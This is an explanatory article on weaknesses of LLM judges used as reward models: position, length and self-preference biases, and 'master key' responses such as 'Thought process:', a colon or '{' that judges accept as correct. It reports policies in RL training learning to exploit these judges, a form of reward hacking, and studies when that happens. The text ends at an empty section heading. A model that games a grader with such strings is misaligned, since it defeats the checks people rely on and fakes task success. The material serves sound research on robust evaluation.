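# Vulnerabilities of generative reward models: judge biases, adversarial tokens and reward hacking

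## What is a generative reward model, and which biases does it have?

A generative reward model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models by writing text. It reads a question and one or more answers and writes a verdict, such as YES, "7 out of 10" or "answer A is better", which a program turns into a number. Developers use that number to rank finished models. They also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and learns to produce more of the kind that score well. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades it is called the judge.

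A judge's verdicts depend partly on things that have little to do with an answer's quality. The biases that researchers have studied longest involve the answer's position in the prompt, its length, and its similarity to the judge's own writing.

### From a verdict to a reward

*GRAM* (2025) describes the older kind of reward model as a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns only a number. Developers train it on pairs of responses, y_a and y_b, in which y_a is preferred, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. A generative reward model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), as other language models do, and its verdict is one of the tokens it predicts. The subtitle of *Generative Verifiers*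 (2024) describes this as "Reward Modeling as Next-Token Prediction".

A program can turn the judge's output into a reward in two ways. It can extract the score from the written text, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes, or it can use the probability of the verdict token, as *RRC* (2026) does. With the second method, a judge that puts 90% on YES yields a reward of 0.9, a finer signal than a plain 1. Using a generative model does not automatically improve training. *RRC* built a generative and a non-generative reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the same preference data, and the generative one was much better at ranking responses but only marginally better as a source of reward.

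*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the set-ups still in use. A judge can score a single answer, or compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. It can also be given a known correct solution, called a reference answer, to check against. Reference answers make a large difference in mathematics. On ten questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and to 3 when it had a reference answer.

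These errors matter most when the judge's verdict is used as a reward. A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong or empty answers it accepts as correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that this rate can be high for some responses with no content, which it calls "master keys". A policy that finds such a response can use it for reward hacking, which means raising its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed, without doing the task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and it proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A judge that gives every answer the same score is useless,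 so any useful judge that departs from true quality is hackable in principle, and the practical question is how it departs.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias when its choice between two answers depends on the order in which they appear. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5 twice on each opening question of MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions, to get pairs of similar answers. They showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30% and whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured whichever came first on 75%. Much of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A", and renaming the assistants reduced the 75% to 11.2%.

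These figures cover both how often a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped and how much those changes favour one position. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It gives the same verdict on 70 pairs, picks whichever answer comes first on 22, and picks whichever comes second on 8. Its verdict is then unstable on 30% of pairs, and its net preference for the first position is 22 − 8 = 14 percentage points. If the split were 15 and 15, the judge would be just as unstable but have no net preference. Studies often report only one of the two quantities, which explains some apparent disagreements in the literature.

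Random noise can also explain some instability. If a judge picks answer A with probability p, independently in each order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the answer order was swapped. For Gemma the figure was 78.8%. Both rates are above one half, so this simple kind of noise cannot account for them.

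Those models are fairly old, but newer judges still have the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges contradicted themselves after a swap in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24.4%. Long texts seem to make this worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), that rate was 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset. The judges of 2023 mostly favoured the first answer, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). The order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries, of which 794 favoured the second answer and one favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference.

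By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports negligible position bias in five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the test was easy, because it used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Zheng and colleagues report that their judges in 2023 also always declared identical answers a tie, but failed on answers that were merely similar.

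*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of the inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering a ranking, because the two answers are close in quality. This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for reinforcement learning, where a judge may have to separate several answers that one policy gave to the same question, and close pairs are likely to be common. Scoring answers one at a time does not eliminate order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) documents effects from the order of the score options and of the criteria in a rubric (a written list of things to check).

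The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and declare a tie unless the verdicts agree. Soumik found that on 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters from 63.5% to 68.2%, while the other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, swapping lowered GPT-4o's score from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76%, because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties. Awuni and colleagues note the same problem in their own data, where a pair counts as a tie if its verdict reverses, and any real preference is lost.

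A more detailed prompt can reduce the ties that swapping the answer order produces. When Soumik combined swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric, Claude Sonnet 4 returned ties on 12.5% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 32.8% for swapping alone. Its agreement with human raters rose to 69.5% from a baseline of 58%. The combination does not always help, since it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

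### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues also ran the first controlled test of this bias. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original, so a list of five items became a repetitive list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

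This bias is hard to measure because longer answers are often more complete. Soumik therefore used two kinds of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete one cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer answer should have won. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs, but their verdicts differed on the padded ones. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It also gives the equivalent difference for pairs with identical content, in which one answer used markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other used plain prose.

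| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones, though its score of −0.12 is a margin of only six verdicts across 50 pairs. The formatting bias is larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama, and people do not appear to share it. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a subset of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

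Other recent work also found that the bias depends on the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four judges, but not in Skywork. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. Doubling an answer's length was correlated with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, but part of that gain may be deserved, since completeness was one of the grading criteria. The researchers had not finished the physician review that could show whether it was.

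*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares how people and a panel of three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the verbosity of various models. The panel's ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This suggests that people react to padding, which word count captures poorly, while the judges respond mostly to length. Averaging the judges' ratings does not fix this, because averaging removes only the errors that the judges do not share.

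The standard correction is the length-controlled win rate, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced for the AlpacaEval benchmark in 2024. It uses a regression to remove the part of a model's win rate that length explains. This needs care, because the truncated answers show that judges are sometimes right to prefer a longer answer. It also corrects only for length. When Awuni and colleagues added length to their statistical controls, judges' preference for their own model family hardly changed. Changing the judging procedure has not worked reliably either. Soumik found no strategy that reduced verbosity bias across all the judges. Reasoning before the verdict lowered formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of it remained.

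### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the models had this bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) defined self-preference as a model rating its own outputs above other texts that human annotators consider equally good. They fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own outputs, and found that self-preference rose and fell linearly with that ability.

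A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, in which case a fair judge would prefer them too. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated this legitimate preference from bias by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding whose answers a program can check. They kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the mathematics set MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one in the pair.

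The 86% may not reflect a bias towards the model's own answers, because a model that got a problem wrong will have trouble recognising a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by collecting verdicts in which the judge's own response did not appear. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), that comparison attributes about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. The direction of the remaining bias also varies between judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 showed no measurable bias either way.

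Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without having the models write anything. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so style could not reveal who had made a selection. They then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without authorship labels, and after controls for selection quality and judge severity, self-preference disappeared, at least among the eight judges whose scores distinguished between selections. The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Labeling a selection "your own" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

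Ansari and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave it. For example, a judge that ranks its own answer third when the others rank it 4.2 on average has a bias of 1.2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers even when the answers were unlabelled, by 1.22 places on average, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

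The two results are consistent if the cause is the writing itself, which Chae and colleagues removed and Ansari and colleagues left in. Evidence from Awuni and colleagues also supports this explanation. No judge in their study saw its own answers, only those of a sibling model from the same family. In all four families, a given candidate received more support from its sibling than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, per token, as other text, and controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the effect. Still, familiarity with the writing seems a better explanation than judges favoring answers because they are their own, and explicit labels seem to be a separate, avoidable source of error.

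The common advice is to use a judge from a different model family. For the families that Awuni and colleagues tested, this would remove an average lift of 6.7 points, which is large compared with the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 in the snapshot they used. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is easier, but it had very little effect in Ansari and colleagues' results. An outside judge also has its own biases, and the choice of judges can decide the result. The make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Mixed panels do help with biases that their members do not share. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found self-preference in all 12 of the models they used to grade image captions, and reduced it with a weighted combination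 of several judges. When a judge must grade its own family, it is worth having it reason first. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, writing out a chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the judge's preference for its own wrong answers, and models trained for long reasoning showed the largest reduction.

### Which biases a policy can exploit

All of these experiments measured judges on fixed sets of answers. In training, the answers change in response to the verdicts, so the biases that matter are those triggered by features the policy controls.

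The trainer, not the policy, controls the order in which the judge reads the answers. If the trainer always shows the policy's answer first, a bias towards the first answer raises the scores of all the policy's answers by roughly the same amount. Training methods that compare each answer with the average of several answers to the same question largely subtract this increase. If the order is random, the bias becomes noise, which slows learning without pushing the policy in any particular direction.

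The policy directly controls the length and formatting of its responses. A judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the same content higher when it has padding and bullet points, so reinforcement learning makes both more frequent. Under Claude Sonnet 4, padding would gain nothing, but bullet points would still raise the score. The policy has only partial control over self-preference. It cannot change which model it is, but it can drift towards phrasing that is more predictable to the judge. If the judge rewards familiarity, using a judge from another model family offers only partial protection. Whether a policy learns to exploit any of these biases also depends on how often it already writes that way before training.

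## Why do judges accept answers that say nothing?

Biases of position, length and style affect how a judge ranks real answers. Some judges also accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a training run that revealed this flaw by accident. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions with reference answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its responses. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the policy's KL divergence, a measure of how far it had moved from its starting point, rose sharply. The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the others with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

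### Why a reference answer should have prevented this

In this kind of training, the judge computes a function J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the policy's response. YES gives a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. The judge only has to find the final answer in o and check that it means the same as a*, so it doesn't need to be able to solve q. This is much easier than grading without a reference, as GPT-4's results in the test by Zheng and colleagues suggest.

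A response like "Solution" contains no final answer, so the right verdict is NO for every question. The researchers' prompt even instructs the judge to output NO if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous".

### The test of ten master keys

To find out how common the flaw is, the researchers submitted ten master keys as responses to every question in five benchmarks. Four of the keys were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (olympiad-level problems) test mathematics, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and open-ended reasoning.

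The table gives the FPRs in percent for eight of the judges. "Worst" is the highest rate for any single key on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Average | Worst | GSM8K average | AIME average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 12.8 | 3.9 |
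| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 4.7 | 28.2 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 17.6 | 0.4 |

Acceptance rates vary widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but on none of the 6,000 questions in Multi-subject RLVR. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1%. Small changes in wording also matter. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but "The solution" on only 7.6%. For reinforcement learning, the worst case is more informative than the average because a policy can exploit the judge with a single string that works.

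The usual checks of a judge's accuracy miss this flaw because they use real answers. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A developer who validated the judge this way would have concluded that it was good, which was true for real answers.

### Larger judges are not safer

The researchers also ran the ten keys on Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest at 0.5B, rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The 0.5B model's low rate does not make it a good judge, because its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10, compared with 0.92 for the 14B model).

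*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* offers a guess at why Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes accept empty answers at different rates. The smallest model may compare text literally and reject anything that looks different. The 1.5B and 3B models may notice rough similarity but be unable to check details, so they accept too much. The 7B and 14B models may be able to compare properly, while the largest may solve the question themselves and neglect the response. This pattern may be specific to Qwen2.5. The two Llama 3 judges had similar rates despite a ninefold difference in size, and the 8B model did not share Qwen2.5-7B's low rate.

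### A second test with very different results

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran a similar test using 13 types of bad answer, each tried on 471 competition-style mathematics problems. The types included lone symbols such as "{", strings of 1,000 random characters, instructions to the grader, and bare assertions such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct." Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the bad answers on average. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the version specialised for mathematics, accepted 12.0%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 23.7%.

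The two studies used different strings, since Huang and colleagues did not include reasoning openers. But both sets contain lone punctuation marks, and the results for these differ widely. Qwen2.5-72B accepted a colon on 86.6% of MATH problems in the master-key test, but accepted symbols on only 0.4% of problems in Huang and colleagues' probe.

The prompts are a more likely cause. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* shows the judge the question, labels the response "Solution Process" and allows only YES or NO as output. Huang and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose judges leaves out the question, labels the response "Extracted Answer", asks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference, and tells the judge to reject nonsense. It also lets the judge write before giving its verdict.

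Leaving out the question seems to account for most of the difference. "One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge" tests its own prompt with the question removed and little else changed. With that version, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a colon as the answer to 6.8% of MATH problems and a comma as the answer to 1.7%. Its average acceptance rate over all ten master keys fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME.

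### Does the judge solve the question itself?

The largest judges may accept empty answers because they solve the problem themselves. The idea came from watching Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes ignored the instruction to compare the response o with the reference a*, and instead worked out its own answer, â, and compared that with a*. A judge that does this outputs YES whenever â matches a*, whatever o contains. The main evidence for this explanation is the effect of removing the question, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to future work.

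If that were the whole explanation, the choice of master key would not matter, because the judge would not be using the response. Qwen2.5-72B comes fairly close to this on GSM8K, where it accepted each of the ten keys on 77% to 91% of problems. On AIME, however, it accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of problems, but a blank space on only 17.9% and the Japanese word for "solution" on 12.9%, so the content of the response did affect the verdict.

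The hypothesis also implies that judges should accept empty answers more often on easy problems, which they can solve, than on hard ones. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 fit this pattern. LLaMA3-70B had a slightly higher FPR on AIME than on GSM8K, although olympiad problems are far harder for it than grade-school arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that inspired the hypothesis, had an FPR six times as high on AIME as on GSM8K. The prompt also makes it harder for judges to solve the problems themselves, because they may write only YES or NO and have no room to work out a solution.

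Removing the question does not always help. On NaturalReasoning, the average for Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge that cannot see the question cannot be solving it, so something else must explain the 50.1%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a more recent result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It audited several judges on the 471 problems that Huang and colleagues used. With Huang and colleagues' prompt, which omits the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%. In the master-key experiments, the same model without the question had accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and on none from GSM8K or AIME. Developers therefore cannot assume that removing the question, which worked with one prompt, will protect a judge under another.

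The 69% also differs from the 8.3% that Huang and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B on lone symbols, possibly because their figure is an average over several symbols, chosen at random for each problem. If a judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and always rejected seven other symbols, its average over the eight would be 8.6%. Lyu and colleagues found that single strings can differ from the average for their type by up to 67 percentage points. Averaging over a type of answer can therefore make a judge look much safer than it is.

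*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that judges let their own knowledge override a comparison. The study replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer. This makes it more plausible that judges habitually solve the question themselves, but neglecting the reference is a different error from neglecting the response, which is what a judge does when it accepts a colon.

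Self-solving probably contributes to Qwen2.5-72B's very high false-positive rates on easy mathematics. It cannot explain why the rates differ between keys, or why errors remain when the question is removed.

### Can an empty answer steer the judge's reasoning?

Huang and colleagues propose a different explanation for judges that write before they decide. The verdict depends on what the judge has written, and a misleading response can lead the judge to write something wrong. In one of their transcripts, for example, the question was a sum whose answer is 0.3, and the response was "{". The judge, a 1.5B model that the researchers had fine-tuned for verification, wrote that the answer was a set containing the single element 0.3, argued that {0.3} and 0.3 are equivalent, and accepted the response. The 0.3 was not in the response, so the judge had filled it in from the reference.

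In support, Huang and colleagues point to xVerify, a discriminative verifier, meaning a judge trained to output its verdict without reasoning first. On average, the 0.5B version accepted 0.1% of the bad answers and the 3B version 0.4%. General-Verifier also rejected all ten master keys on every GSM8K, MATH and AIME problem in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), which took each judge's verdict from the first token it generated. With its own default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

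However, steering cannot be the general cause. Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B had failure rates of 66.8% and 80.6% when answering directly, as xVerify does. Their prompt allows no text before the verdict, so there was nothing to steer.

What separates them from xVerify is training. Huang and colleagues suggest this themselves as a second factor: a model trained only to sort right answers from wrong ones may learn to disregard surface features. The master-key results agree. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers to output only YES or NO had an average FPR of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model, and adding empty openers to that training data brought the rate close to zero. Fine-tuning is not enough by itself, though. The 1.5B judge that misread "{" had also been through fine-tuning, but to write reasoning first, and its average rate in the probe was 18.8%, up from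 12.3% for the model it started from. (Its prompt had changed as well, to include the question.)

The "{" transcript suggests a simpler explanation that could cover both kinds of judge. In the master-key prompt, the response comes directly before the reference answer. A question followed by "Solution" and the correct answer reads much like a worked exercise, and a language model may treat the reference as the end of the response. This would explain why openers often work better than full stops, and why removing the question helps when the reference is a bare number. None of these experiments tested this conjecture. An easy first test would be to move the reference answer to the top of the prompt, although the judge in the transcript saw the reference first and still made the mistake.

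### Newer judges

Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. Li and colleagues tried the same ten master keys on some later open models and counted a problem as a failure if at least one key worked. Qwen3-30B failed on 79% to 98% of problems, depending on the benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B on 33% to 99%, and Gemma 3 4B on 42% to 92%. These figures are not comparable with the averages in the table, because ten keys that each worked independently on 10% of problems would produce a failure rate of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The results do show that later models still have the flaw.

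Two open models from 2026 did better in the audit by Lyu and colleagues, which used 14 fixed strings and the prompt without the question. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems, but "{" on 84.7%, so it would look safe in a test that used only reasoning openers. The near-perfect result for Qwen3.8-27B covers only 14 strings and one prompt, and these rates can change a lot with the prompt, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B.

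Published tests of master keys on proprietary models appear to stop at o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, though developers now grade with much newer systems. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), for example, takes the majority verdict of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini-3.6 Flash on short answers. Two of the three would have to accept a master key for it to count as correct, but how often any of them would do so is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment with wrong references, in which GPT-5 lost less than 3 points of accuracy on every dataset, while GPT-4o lost up to 49. This gives some reason to expect that newer proprietary judges stick more closely to the comparison they are asked to make, but the experiment did not test empty answers.

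## When does a policy learn to exploit its judge?

A flaw in a judge harms training only if the policy finds it, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts whether it will. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using a rule-based program to compare each answer with the reference. Such rules miss many correct answers written in an unusual form, so a judge rechecked every answer the program rejected. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model for this job, the same one that read "{" as a set. On those rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the model's recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62 and also improved its precision.

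To check whether the reward still tracked answer quality, GPT-4o regraded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. It served as a gold judge, a stronger grader whose scores stand in for true quality and don't affect training. The two sets of scores agreed for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply, because the policy had started to answer with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. The same judge failed on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on one and 200 on the other, which consisted of general science questions. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 36.4% before any training. Training with the rules alone raised the score to 41.4%.

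With xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The 1.5B model without fine-tuning also wasn't exploited during training. This is harder to explain, because that model accepted lone symbols in 23.6% of static tests, not much below the fine-tuned version's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues guess that their policies were too weak to exploit it.

### Exposure

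Lyu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. A pattern's propensity is how often the policy produces it before training. Its exposure is its propensity multiplied by the judge's false positive rate for that pattern, which the study expresses as the expected number of rewarded responses per training step.

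Suppose each training step has 256 responses. A pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. Another pattern, produced 0.5% of the time and accepted 90% of the time, earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second fools the judge more reliably.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 types under study. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each. They rotated these rates across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judges. They then ran 300 steps of training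 against each of seven judges and recorded which pattern took hold first.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest FPR in six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it ranked highest on neither FPR nor propensity, only on their product. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, each from its own starting policy, give better evidence. Their fine-tuning data contained just two planted patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the data and chosen so that the pattern with the higher exposure had the lower value on one of the two factors. One pair was very close to the example above, with exposures of 3.3 and 1.4, and the policy exploited the more frequent pattern first even though the judge accepted the other one more often. In all six runs,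 the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, it began at around step 280 divided by the exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps. This helps explain the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of the 1.5B judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, a much larger difference than the averages over symbols had suggested. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in one, the only run against that judge in which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

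To test the effect of patching a single flaw, the researchers repeated four runs with one pattern masked, meaning that a rule rejected it outright. They recorded their predictions beforehand. In two runs they masked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the same pattern won as before. In the other two they masked the previous winner, and a different pattern took over with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and FPR alone predicted it in none. In the remaining run, exposure predicted a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely more often than the policy's ordinary output (26%). That pattern never spread because of how the training method turns rewards into updates.

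### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The method in these runs was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer with reward r gets the advantage (r − m)/s, where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, then m = q and s = √(8q(1 − q)/7), so each accepted answer has an advantage of

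√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

When the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. When it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. A successful exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on problems where the judge rejects every other answer.

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, which the policy had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard set, in 12 of 21 runs with planted patterns. On the easy set, the policy did not learn to exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on both sets, but the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard set.

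Whether GRPO reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the judge accepts the policy's other responses. For example, a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time would do far better than average on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all responses, so GRPO would reinforce it. On easy problems, where they accepted about 64%, the same pattern would do slightly worse than average and GRPO would suppress it. This explains the failed prediction in the masking test. A version of exposure that subtracts the average acceptance rate also separates exploited from unexploited patterns somewhat better than plain exposure does. However, the evidence on difficulty is weakened by the fact that the hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources.

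### What exposure does not predict

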